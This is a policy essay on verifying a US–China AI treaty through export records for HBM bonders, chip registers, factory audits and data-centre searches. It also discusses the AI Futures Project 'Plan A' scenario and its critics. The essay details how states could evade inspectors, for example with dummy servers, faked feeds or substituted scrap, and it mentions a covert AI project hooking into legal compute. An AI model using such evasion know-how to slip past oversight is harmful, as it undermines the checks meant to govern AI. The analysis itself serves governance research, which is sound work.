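On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools it sees as vital to national security and its competition with Washington. The draft would amend a catalogue that CSET, which translated the 2025 version, counts as one of China's three main export control documents. The other two list dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

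The draft does cover packaging to some extent. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an item-by-item account of the annex from a small explainer site, lists advanced packaging and AI chip design at 14 nanometers or below among the technologies that would need a licence. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) instead mentions *design* technologies for 2.5D and 3D AI chips (those with dies side by side on an interposer or stacked on top of each other). *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft also covers design technologies for some memory chips. These descriptions leave it unclear whether a Chinese memory maker would need a licence to share its recipe for stacking HBM.

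The bonders are almost certainly not covered. The ministries' announcement, 商务部 (2026), extends the controls to key equipment in the solar industry but not in AI. The commerce ministry also said that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Under this catalogue, Naura could therefore sell a bonder abroad without a licence, though the ministry could add bonders to a dual-use list. If the packaging item does include stacking recipes, China would be allowing exports of the machine while restricting the knowledge a buyer most needs. That would help a treaty, but only against buyers without experience of their own.

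China has written much stricter rules for other industries. Solar companies would need a licence to export, install, adjust or upgrade a production line that uses the listed technologies, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The commerce ministry's rare-earth rules of October 2025, 商务部 (2025), covered know-how for assembling, repairing and upgrading production lines. They also required a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods and services if the exporter knew that these would substantially help rare-earth production abroad, and they applied to individual Chinese citizens. China suspended the rules a month later for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States, so they show that it can draft such rules but are weaker evidence that it will enforce them.

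The difference is probably commercial. China leads the world in solar equipment and rare earths and wants to keep that lead. In chip tools it is catching up, and its firms want customers. A solar executive told Global Times that the strategy was to open up mature technologies fully while guarding advanced ones. 华尔街见闻 reports that the ministry similarly plans to drop technologies from the catalogue once they are outdated. This makes sense for trade policy but not for a treaty, because China would stop controlling a bonder just as it became cheap and widely available, and a violator could still use that outdated bonder with older memory to make dangerous chips.

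Chinese officials also give safety reasons. According to Xinhua, the ministry worries that non-state groups could obtain AI tools for writing malicious code. One researcher told Global Times that the AI controls were a new measure against proliferation, while the industry analyst Lian Jye Su told Chan that they could be a response to Western restrictions. Both may be right, but the exemptions suggest that Beijing mainly wants to decide who gets its technology and doesn't necessarily want to limit it to a few states. Xinhua reports near-automatic licences for AI technology sent abroad to have chips manufactured, and easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. Those members could be the first foreign customers for Chinese chip factories.

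China has also shown that it will stop a company from taking its designs and engineers abroad. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, recounts how the AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks of the news and banned the sale in April 2026. Manus abandoned it in August. A bonder start-up that tried the same thing would probably meet a similar response, but a single engineer who took a job abroad would be much harder to stop.

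The October proposal's registration requirement took effect at once and is its most useful part for verification. Companies must register before they export a listed technology and, under the ministry's announcement, give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Token Runner notes that registration is not a licence, and the records stay with Chinese officials. But a treaty inspector would want much the same information about a bonder, so China already has most of the administrative system needed to collect it.

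### Exporters inside and outside the treaty

If China joined a treaty and reported its bonder exports, inspectors would recover part of what they had lost. They would know which foreign factories had Chinese bonders and could check each Chinese report against the importer's own declaration. Nuclear inspectors already do this. Under the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and access, states report exports of items such as centrifuge parts every quarter, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm them. China's own protocol, in force since 2002, covers its exports to states without nuclear weapons, so Beijing has accepted this kind of reporting before.

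In some cases, a Chinese report would be weaker evidence than a Korean one is today. Hanmi has little reason to help China hide a bonder, but Beijing might help a close partner hide one, and then both reports would be false. A Chinese report on a sale to a rival such as India would be about as good as Hanmi's.

Inspectors could make collusion harder by counting machines at the toolmaker's factory. Suppose Naura built 100 bonders, and inspectors found 70 in declared Chinese factories and 26 in declared factories abroad, leaving four missing. At the ideal speed used earlier, four bonders could stack enough memory for about 44,000 H100s a year, so the count would have to be nearly exact. Inspectors would also need to know about every toolmaker, and Aishengna's three years of obscurity show that this can't be assumed.

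If the exporter were outside the treaty, parties would still have to declare any bonders they bought from it, but inspectors would have no sales reports to check those declarations against. A party that meant to cheat could therefore buy bonders from it and not declare them. The parties could respond by agreeing to buy only from toolmakers that report their sales. Any other bonder that inspectors found in a party's territory would then be evidence of a violation, whatever its stated purpose. States outside the treaty could still buy from any toolmaker.

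China is unlikely to start outside the treaty, because a treaty without it would make little sense. China is more likely to join and later withdraw, and by then it might have foreign customers who depend on its parts and service. Another state could also copy the bonder later and never join.

### Duties on exporters

The treaty terms below would cover most of the routes, and nearly all of them have some precedent.

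| Duty | What it would require for a bonder | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Report exports | The toolmaker reports the model, serial number, buyer and address before shipping, and the importer confirms arrival | Export reports under the Additional Protocol |
| Allow end-use checks | Inspectors can visit the machine at short notice, and the toolmaker cuts off parts and service if the owner refuses | US end-use checks on exported technology |
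| Control resale | The owner needs consent to sell, lend or move the machine, and any new owner accepts the same conditions | Nuclear Suppliers Group rules on retransfers |
| Declare old contracts | The exporter lists all unfinished orders when it signs | None close; the dispute over Pakistan's reactors shows the need |

The definition of an export should include a company's shipments to its own factories abroad. Otherwise a Chinese packaging firm could move a bonder to its own plant in Malaysia without reporting it, because no sale takes place. The definition should also include the recipes and training that come with a machine, since an inexperienced buyer lacks these. Reporting every motor and camera would give inspectors too much paperwork, so the reporting duty for components should probably cover only parts made specifically for bonders.

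End-use checks need a deadline. For years American officials struggled to arrange them at Chinese companies. In October 2022 the United States announced that a company would face restrictions if its government hadn't allowed a check within 60 days, and heavier ones after another 60. China's commerce ministry then allowed more checks, and the United States removed dozens of Chinese firms from its list of unverified buyers over the following year. The threat worked because the firms wanted American goods. If Beijing was willing, it could put similar pressure on foreign buyers that needed spare parts from a Chinese toolmaker.

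Conditions on resale are harder to enforce because the seller may not know that a machine has moved. Some Japanese makers of precision machine tools fit a sensor that locks the machine when someone relocates it, and only the manufacturer can unlock it. Bonder makers could do the same. The lock would work well against a buyer acting alone, but not if the toolmaker was helping the buyer.

China could hardly object to such terms in principle, because it imposes similar ones itself. The law firm Han Kun's *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (2026) describes a ban China announced in January 2026 on dual-use exports to Japan's military and to any other user who would strengthen that military. Anyone who passes on the goods in breach of the ban is legally liable. China might still object to foreign inspectors checking its customers and to reporting sales that its competitors would like to know about. The treaty body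 could keep prices and customer names confidential, as nuclear inspectors do with commercial secrets.

Reporting would also remove most of the harm from price competition, because it matters much less whether Hanmi or Naura wins an order if both report their sales. Sales of whole production lines need a stricter rule, and the consensus requirement in Scher and colleagues' draft seems right. For a single bonder going to a declared factory, prompt reporting and a right to inspect would probably be enough, and China would be far more likely to agree to that than to a consensus requirement.

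## How much weight to give a check that will erode

Even if exporters report their sales, bonder records will probably lose much of their power within a few years of a treaty's start. Negotiators need some idea of what the records are worth before they commit inspectors, money or concessions to them. A check that lasts five years can be very valuable if no other check is ready, but it can be nearly worthless if a violator already has enough hidden chips. The examples below use invented detection rates, production rates and limits to show how the factors combine.

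### What the check adds to other layers

Suppose supplier sales records have a 50% chance of catching a violation, factory inspections 40%, and a register of chips 30%. If these checks work independently, the chance that a violation escapes all three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so together they catch 79% of violations. Without the sales records, the other two catch 58%, so the records add 21 percentage points.

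Multiplying the records' own detection rate by the chance that every other layer misses gives the same figure more quickly (0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21). A check adds more when the other layers miss more, so a mediocre check that is the only one working can add more than a good check alongside others that already catch almost everything.

The records add those 21 points only until a copied bonder exists. That takes 4.8 years on average under the lognormal estimate used earlier. Averaged over a 15-year treaty, they add 21 × 4.8/15, or about 7 points.

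That average assumes the other layers work from the first day, which is unlikely because inspectors need training and a chip register needs data. If the other two layers take three years to start working, the records add their full 50 points during that time, which raises their average contribution over the treaty to about 12 points. A copying program already under way lowers that figure. If the program is three years old at signature and hasn't yet succeeded, the records last only another 2.1 years on average.

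| Average points added over 15 years | Other layers ready at signature | Other layers ready after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Copying program starts at signature | 7 | 12 |
| Program already three years old | 3 | 6 |

These averages also assume that a violation is equally likely in any year. A state copying a bonder knows when its copy works, and inspectors may not, so a patient government would wait until then to violate the treaty. The records would then never reveal the violation, but they would have delayed it by several years. Against a careful violator, their benefit is therefore better measured in years of delay than in probability of detection.

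The calculation depends heavily on the layers being independent. If the sales records would catch every violation that the inspections or the register would catch, the three together catch only 50% of violations, and the records add 10 points. With the same three detection rates but as little overlap as possible between the layers, the records add 30 points.

The layers will inevitably share some weaknesses. Factory inspectors use the sales records to know how many bonders they should find, so an unrecorded bonder also makes the inspections less effective. A government could also defeat every layer at once by expelling the inspectors or placing a spy among them. If there is a 20% chance of such a failure, and each layer's overall detection rate stays the same, the combined detection rate is 71% instead of 79%. Designers can't measure this overlap precisely, but they can ask what a violator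 would have to do to beat each pair of layers, and fund the pairs that would require two separate deceptions.

### The last missing input

Because an undeclared AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, the last input to become available sets the date.

Suppose three inputs each have a 60% chance of being copied by year five, the lognormal curve's figure for a single tool. If the three efforts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three inputs have been copied by then is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%. If the efforts all succeed or fail together, the chance is still 60%. A designer who accepts a one-in-ten risk could rely on three independent inputs for about 4.4 years, but on three linked inputs for only 3 years, the same as for a single input.

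China's progress on different packaging tools is probably strongly correlated. The same government pays for them, Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing each work on several steps, and a memory maker that has had a good experience with one domestic tool will be readier to try the next. Progress on lithography is more independent because its optics and light sources have little in common with a bonder. Lithography is also much further behind, but even if China can't copy an advanced lithography machine until the mid-2030s, that may not rule out a secret chip line there before then.

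But copying is only one way to get an input. SMIC already owns imported machines that can print 7-nanometer chips, so a violator might try to divert processor dies from a declared factory. It could also store an input in advance. Huawei had time to stockpile a year's supply of HBM because the US plan to restrict it leaked nearly six months early, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP. A designer can also do without an input and accept lower performance, as Huawei did with its LPDDR chips.

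Each of these ways around copying removes a factor from the multiplication. If the violator has stockpiled one input, the chance of having all three by year five rises from 22% to 36%. If it has stockpiled two, the chance is back to 60%, because it has only one tool left to copy.

So a long list of chokepoints is weaker evidence than it looks. A treaty designer needs to find the input that a particular state can't copy, store, divert or design around, and that input may differ from state to state. For a country without a memory industry, it is probably the memory dies. For China, bonders become more important as the stock of foreign HBM runs down, but only if LPDDR chips turn out to be poor at training.

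### From a copied tool to a dangerous number of chips

A violator with a working bonder still needs time to build a dangerous stock of chips. Suppose a state has copied the bonder by year five. It spends two years building a secret line and raising its yield, then starts production in year seven at 50,000 H100-equivalents a year. If the treaty's designers set the danger point at 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, the state reaches it in year nine, four years after the sales records stopped working as a check.

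Other checks have those four years to detect the line. If they have a 20% chance of detecting it each year while the state builds and runs it, they have a 59% chance of detecting it before year nine.

The delay is sensitive to the assumptions, though:

| Change to the example | When the state reaches the danger point |
|---|---|
| None | Year 9 |
| Output is 10,000 in the first year, 30,000 in the second, then 50,000 | Just after year 10 |
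| The state prepares the site while the toolmaker finishes the bonder, so production starts after six months | Year 7.5 |
| The danger point is 10,000 H100-equivalents | Year 7.2 |
| The danger point is 1,000 H100-equivalents | About a week after production starts |

The last row applies to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, where 1,000 H100s would be enough for a serious violation. Accumulating so few chips takes so little time that it gives almost no warning. Nearly all the warning comes while the state is building the line, and a competent violator would do much of that work before the bonder was ready.

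Chip wear makes much larger violations somewhat easier to detect. One reader of AI Futures Project's latest scenario suggested that most AI chips break after about five years of use. This is only a comment on a web forum, but if it is roughly right, a production line making 50,000 chips a year could keep at most about 250,000 working at once. A state that wanted half a million would need a bigger factory, which would be easier to notice.

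The parties also have to know that the delay has begun. Aishengna worked on lithography machines for almost three years before Reuters named it. In the original example, if inspectors learned of a copied bonder three years late and only then started looking for a factory, they would have one year left, and their chance of finding it in time would fall from 59% to 20%.

### Chips that already exist

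Bonder records do not help find chips that a state hid before the treaty began. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. In their work on monitoring, the US National Academies treat hidden stocks of weapons and material separately from secret production, and roughly estimate how much of each could escape detection. An AI treaty needs both estimates because the larger one determines how much a violator can do.

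Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) provides the best starting point for estimating hidden chips. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. Even the low end of its range, 290,000, is nearly three times the limit in the example above.

Epoch AI reached the estimate in two ways. The first started from the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that total: about 141,000 allegedly diverted through employees of the server maker Supermicro, and about 111,000 that seem to be missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The researchers then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

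For the second approach, the researchers started with the black market inside China. They multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each handled and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, which gave a median of about 700,000. The two approaches rely partly on the same press reports, so their agreement is only moderately reassuring.

The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is no strong reason to think chip smugglers are caught as often as tax evaders, and Epoch AI's researchers say the evidence can't settle the matter. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk separately estimated the total at 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. But that estimate built on an earlier CNAS estimate that Epoch AI also used, so it isn't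 fully independent either.

The secret line in the example would take 13 years to make 660,000 H100-equivalents. If that many had been smuggled in before a treaty began and inspectors found 85% of them at the start, the 99,000 they missed would nearly reach the 100,000 limit on the first day, even if no one had copied a bonder. Tracking bonders carefully but neglecting the opening inventory of chips would therefore leave the faster way of building a secret stockpile unchecked.

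Legal imports could be larger still. IFP estimated that a US licensing rule could permit exports of up to a million chips to China, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. Those chips would at least have their own sales records, so inspectors would know whom to ask about them.

Bonder records become more useful as the hidden chips wear out. If a fifth of them fail each year, a hidden stock of 100,000 falls to about 33,000 after five years. The violator then needs replacements, and it can't buy them without risking exposure. If the bonder sales records held up for those five years, they would also have kept it from making replacements. A copied bonder would then arrive at about the time the violator most needed one. Chips that a state keeps switched off would presumably last longer, so the chip inventory is still needed alongside the records.

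### Plan A's estimate of a covert project

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gives the most detailed public account of how much a government could do with hidden chips. In this year-by-year scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group puts the chance that something like it will happen at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

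Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, describes the verification scheme, in which the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that the other side can audit. Most chips are easy to find because they sit in enormous data centers. Investigators look for the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

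The scenario then assumes that China cheats as much as it can and uses the hidden chips to build dangerous military AI. The fear is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, speeding up their own improvement. AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to cause one, mainly because it would have little computing power. The agreement should therefore achieve its aims within ten to twenty years.

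A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the same relationship holds when computing power is reduced, a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would be about 19 times slower than one with all of it. Progress that took the whole field eight months would take the covert project more than 12 years.

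If the 1.5% is too low and there are twice as many hidden chips, the same rule implies that the project would go about 1.6 times faster and take about six years instead of ten. This is a realistic worry, because Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China alone was about 3% of the world's stock. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Plan A's agreement begins several years later, when the chips smuggled by 2025 will be a much smaller share of the total, and investigators would find some of them. However, smuggling has also continued.

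Secret production would make less difference. On Epoch AI's figures, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a hidden stock of 1.5% would be 330,000. If no chips wore out, a line that added 50,000 a year from year seven would make that stock 45% larger by year ten and the project about 30% faster. That isn't trivial, but a mistake in the opening inventory could easily matter more. Astral Codex Ten calls control over the chip supply the easy part because so few companies and factories are involved. That is true at the start of an agreement, but it would gradually become less true as copied tools came into use.

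### Objections to Plan A

Several objections to Plan A would also affect the value of equipment checks. Forethought argues that the main danger may be declared data centers rather than hidden chips. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the agreement holds back improvements in software. If a government then broke the agreement using its declared data centers, the intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster in 2033 than it would have without the deal, and about 600 times faster in 2040, when a year's progress might take a day.

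Plan A would address this by putting each side's data centers where the other can destroy them. Forethought replies that the violator might finish its intelligence explosion if detecting the violation or destroying the data centers took even a few days. The other government might also decide not to act, since it would lose its own data centers in retaliation. Forethought leans towards doing the reverse at first, by stopping chip production and letting software improve slowly. Bonder records would not help against a violator that seized its own declared data centers, but they would matter a great deal under Forethought's alternative, which depends on nobody making chips.

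The number of legal chips may also affect how dangerous hidden ones are, but it is unclear whether hidden chips would be more or less dangerous when legal ones are scarce. In a comment on the scenario's announcement, one reader proposed dismantling the whole chip supply chain and estimated that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years. AI Futures Project replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in Plan A's world, where everyone else has vastly more, but might gain a real one in a world that had given up advanced chips. The commenter thought that espionage would probably expose such a project, and that Plan A's world was more vulnerable because a covert project that built a smarter AI could connect it to some of the legal computing power and robots.

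Other critics doubt that anyone would act on a detected violation. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can show a missile launch, whereas evidence of dangerous AI work would probably reach leaders as a dispute among experts. It also criticizes the plan for having no procedure, short of threats, for settling such disputes. AI Futures Project replied that even a loosely structured agreement would improve on the status quo. The criticism also applies to a missing bonder, since its owner can always say it was scrapped. If governments acted on only half the violations the sales records exposed, the 21 points in the first example would shrink to about 10.

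Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification can't resolve the dispute over who keeps the lead. The terms that would attract China, access to algorithms and time to catch up, could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. This argument is about whether a treaty will exist, and it has little bearing on how much to spend on bonders if one does.

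The length of the agreement matters more. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts that Plan A would work as written and thinks a full shutdown has a better chance. A shutdown might have to last for many decades. Over 50 years, sales records that worked for 4.8 years would add an average of only 2 points.

### When a violation needs fewer chips

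A fixed limit on undeclared chips gets less safe as algorithms improve, because a violator can do more with each chip. Astral Codex Ten warns that training that needs a city-sized data center today may eventually need only the equipment of a university laboratory. A few scattered machines would then be enough for that training, and agreements between governments that don't trust each other would stop working.

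Suppose the number of chips needed for a dangerous violation starts at 100,000 and halves every two years. By year seven, when the secret line in the earlier example starts production, the violator needs fewer than 9,000. The line makes that many in about two months, so the violator reaches the danger point shortly after year seven instead of in year nine.

The effect on existing chips may be worse. A hidden stock of 20,000 chips is only a fifth of what the violator needs when the treaty is signed, but it becomes sufficient after 4.6 years. The median replication time on the lognormal curve is also 4.6 years, so in this example the bonder records have an even chance of still working when the hidden stock makes them irrelevant. If a fifth of the hidden chips also fail each year, the stock doesn't become sufficient until year 13, so chip durability may deserve as much research as bonder replication.

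Two commenters on AI Futures Project's announcement disagree about how far the number of chips a covert project needs could fall. One expects researchers to find a far more efficient learning algorithm that could run on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research. The other thinks this is unlikely because about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on working at large scale. If that is right, many published improvements would be of little use to a small covert project.

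Plan A tries to slow improvements in algorithms, but it also requires companies to publish their research, which a covert project could read. Forethought suggests that legal projects could favor methods that only work with huge amounts of computing power, or that run badly on the hardware a covert project is likely to have. Neither idea would protect a treaty against a breakthrough that worked on any chip.

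### When to invest heavily

Sales reports for a few hundred bonders a year are cheap enough to collect that a treaty should require them in almost any case. It is harder to decide whether to station permanent inspectors, put counters inside the machines, or offer concessions on supply to keep a state from making its own bonders.

That level of spending makes sense if the copying program is young, the other layers will be ready within a few years, inspectors have found most existing chips, and a violator would need many new ones. A treaty that limits large clusters could meet these conditions for a state that has memory factories but has barely begun work on bonders. The records would then protect the treaty while it had little other protection, and the time needed to build a factory and accumulate chips would give the other layers a second chance.

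*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* by Allison and Herzog (2025) supports spending early on detection. Their model compares a state's growing ability to hide a nuclear program with inspectors' ability to find it, which improves in steps. With two modest upgrades, in years three and seven, concealment overtakes detection after a little over six years, and there is a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt to build a weapon within ten years. Three larger upgrades, in years one, three and six, cut that chance to 0.3%. When concealment improves quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large.

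The numbers in the model are illustrative, and the very low figure is partly due to the ten-year horizon. By the model's formula, concealment overtakes the improved detection about four months after the ten years end. The upgrades delayed that point by roughly four years, which helps only if inspectors have another check ready by then. They also made almost no difference in the scenario where concealment technology doubled every seven months.

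For China, bonder records look like a temporary check, and perhaps a brief one. Naura already has a machine at a customer, so the lower row of the first table is more realistic, and a Chinese copy may exist by the time anyone signs a treaty. The records would still be worth collecting while inspectors set up other checks, but not if getting them meant giving up access to chip factories or data centers.

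The records become harmful if inspectors keep treating them as evidence after they have stopped working. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a state is making chips in secret, and then find nothing wrong in the bonder records. If the records would reveal half of all violations, the clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. But by year five of a copying program there is a 60% chance that a domestic bonder exists, in which case the records would reveal nothing. Allowing for that, the chance falls only to about 8%. If the state waited for its own bonder before it started, the clean result is no evidence and the chance stays at 10%.

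## Which other checks can take over

Once a state makes its own bonders, verifiers depend much more on access to toolmakers, chip plants and data centers inside that state. Its government can refuse or delay that access, or stage what inspectors see, but it has no such control over a foreign supplier's records.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes unilateral checks, such as satellite imagery, from cooperative checks, which need the active help of the state under suspicion. Supplier records come close to a unilateral check, but most of the checks that could replace them are cooperative.

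Scher and Thiergart give the broadest set of lead times for these replacements. Their estimates cover design and setup but not the time needed to negotiate a treaty, and they assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. They call the estimates quick and preliminary and have low confidence in most of them. The estimates are probably more reliable as a ranking than as dates.

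### Domestic toolmakers

Reports from domestic suppliers are the most direct replacement for reports from foreign ones. Naura, for example, would report its sales within China as well as its exports, and inspectors would compare those reports with a count of shipments at its factory gate. They would need to see crates and serial numbers but not designs, so a government worried about commercial secrets could probably accept the check.

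Existing treaty proposals contain little detail on how this would work. Scher and Thiergart include a registry of important production sites in the chip supply chain. They also think parties could, within two years, set up joint monitoring of everything entering and leaving data centers. They take this idea from the START nuclear treaty, whose inspectors watched the gates of missile factories. Monitoring the gates of a toolmaker's factory should take no longer to arrange.

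Inspectors would also have to test the toolmaker's declaration. Suppose each bonder contains two bonding heads, and Naura declared 100 bonders in a year when it bought 240 heads. The extra 40 might be spares, or they might have gone into 20 undeclared machines. Chip plants would have to declare their bonders too. If inspectors found a domestic bonder at CXMT that was on no toolmaker's production list, either a known toolmaker had lied or there was a toolmaker they didn't know about.

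The main weakness of this check is that it could miss a toolmaker inspectors don't know about, as Aishengna was until July 2026. Inspectors would also have to list the prototypes in toolmakers' laboratories, because even one crude bonder could produce enough for a violation. The check gets weaker as more firms learn to copy the tool. Verification would be easier if the expected consolidation among Chinese toolmakers left only a few large ones.

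### Parts and materials

A domestically made bonder may still contain foreign parts. A state that copies foreign machines usually replaces those parts last, so records of specialised parts could remain useful for some years after records of whole machines stop being useful. Because the parts suppliers are abroad, their records would also preserve some of the independence that verifiers lose when they can no longer rely on Hanmi's.

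Scher and Thiergart estimate that tracking parts and materials across the chip supply chain would take one to three years to set up. They rate this as only moderately feasible and are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. They estimate that intelligence agencies could start following payments for unusual components in under a year.

A factory uses more of the materials that go into every HBM stack, such as the resin or film that fills the gaps between dies, as it makes more stacks, but the quantities are tiny. A stack covers about a square centimeter and each gap is roughly two hundredths of a millimeter high, so the 14,000 stacks in the earlier example of a crude bonder would need about a quarter of a liter of filler. No supplier would notice if that much went missing. Records of parts and materials are therefore more likely to reveal a program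 to build bonders than a small secret line that uses them.

The copying program weakens this check directly, because each time a Chinese firm learns to make another part, a foreign supplier drops out of the records.

### Memory, processor and packaging plants

A state that has copied only a bonder still needs dies, and it will most likely get them from a plant that inspectors already know about. When inspectors can no longer rely on tracking bonders, they can check whether any dies are missing from known plants.

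Scher and Thiergart think that inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories could start in under a year. Inspectors would install cameras, interview staff, audit inventories and check that a plant's real capacity matches its declared capacity. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's online version of the draft treaty's text and notes, recommends monitoring HBM production and processor die fabrication first, then packaging, testing and server assembly.

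The number of sites is manageable. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate leading AI chips, though memory and packaging plants would add to that. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. Counting output accurately enough is probably a bigger problem than finding enough inspectors, because a dangerous diversion could be a tiny share of a plant's output.

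Material accounting compares what enters a plant with what the plant ships, keeps and throws away. Suppose CXMT starts 30,000 HBM wafers in a month, each with 500 memory dies. That makes 15 million dies, of which 70% work. The crude bonder in the earlier example used 112,000 dies, less than 1% of the month's total. The plant could hide the theft by reporting those dies as defective and putting blank pieces of silicon in the scrap instead.

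The blanks would make up 2.5% of the month's 4.5 million rejects. If inspectors tested 100 rejects chosen at random, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one blank. If the plant spread the theft over a year, the blanks would be rarer, but inspectors who tested 100 rejects every month would still have about a 92% chance of finding one by the end of the year.

So testing a modest number of rejects can be very effective, provided that inspectors choose which ones. The plant might try other tricks, such as recording whole wafers as broken, so inspectors would need a similar check at every step where material can drop out of the count.

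Processor dies are harder to account for because a violator needs fewer of them. About 60 dies the size of an H100's fit on one wafer. Even if a violator needed 2,000 working dies and only a third of those made worked, 100 wafers would be enough, and those fit in four standard carriers. Processor plants still deserve the most attention because every AI chip needs a processor, while some, such as Huawei's LPDDR chips, don't use HBM.

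Copying a bonder does little to weaken these checks. Copying most of the tools in a memory or processor plant would weaken them much more, because the state could then make its own dies in a secret plant instead of stealing them. Koopmanschap and Barten think covert chip factories will become feasible only as the compute limit in a treaty falls, because a smaller and simpler factory could then make enough chips to break the limit. Even then, they expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the data center that uses its chips. But a packaging line supplied with stolen dies could be much smaller.

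If a state stopped cooperating at a plant, the other parties could demand that the plant be closed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to confirm a shutdown. Both need less access than counting dies. However, a government would give up a valuable factory only in a serious crisis.

### Registers that follow each chip

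A chip register records the owner and location of every AI chip, and owners update it when they sell or move one. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set one up in under a year. States would declare their data centers, and inspectors would visit these sites to confirm that a random sample of the listed chips was there.

The register can't replace bonder records by itself, because chips from a secret production line would never enter it. But it does make any unlisted chip suspicious. It also makes it harder for a violator to take chips from a declared factory or data center, which might otherwise be easier than making them.

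In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ways to find exported chips, limited to methods that could work within about a year. They rate the effectiveness of document checks as low and that of on-site inspections as high, though inspections are intrusive and expensive. Remote video falls in between, partly because an owner could use AI to fake the feed. A more unusual option is to ask owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which an owner who has already smuggled them away can't do.

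Inspectors can be fooled in person too. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the defendants put manufacturers' labels and serial numbers on dummy servers to stand in for equipment they had shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A government could stage a much more convincing deception, so inspectors would have to run the chips as well as read their labels.

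Chips can also help locate themselves. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times its reply. Since signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be near the server. Avellar and Grunewald think this could work within about a year, although it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years.

The difference probably reflects who each pair is trying to catch. Avellar and Grunewald are mainly concerned with smugglers. Scher and Thiergart assume that a powerful government has the chip and may extract the secret digital key that identifies it, which would let another device impersonate the chip. An H100 has such a key, but they think existing chips are probably not secure enough against this attack. The longer estimate is safer to use for a treaty.

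This check becomes even weaker if a state also makes its own AI chips. Verifiers could perhaps persuade Nvidia to add a location feature they trust, but they would have less reason to trust one that Huawei added under Chinese government supervision.

### Searches for undeclared data centers

Chips from a secret production line have to go somewhere, so verifiers can also look for the data center that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of a treaty into three problems: stopping violations at monitored facilities, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden computing capacity. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

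They also point out that if every new chip is monitored, inspectors need to find hidden capacity only once, when the treaty starts. A copied bonder could let new chips keep reaching hidden sites, so inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as the treaty lasted.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites cannot reliably identify data centers below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, largely because smaller sites have less distinctive cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data center might stand out because it needs a large array of cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

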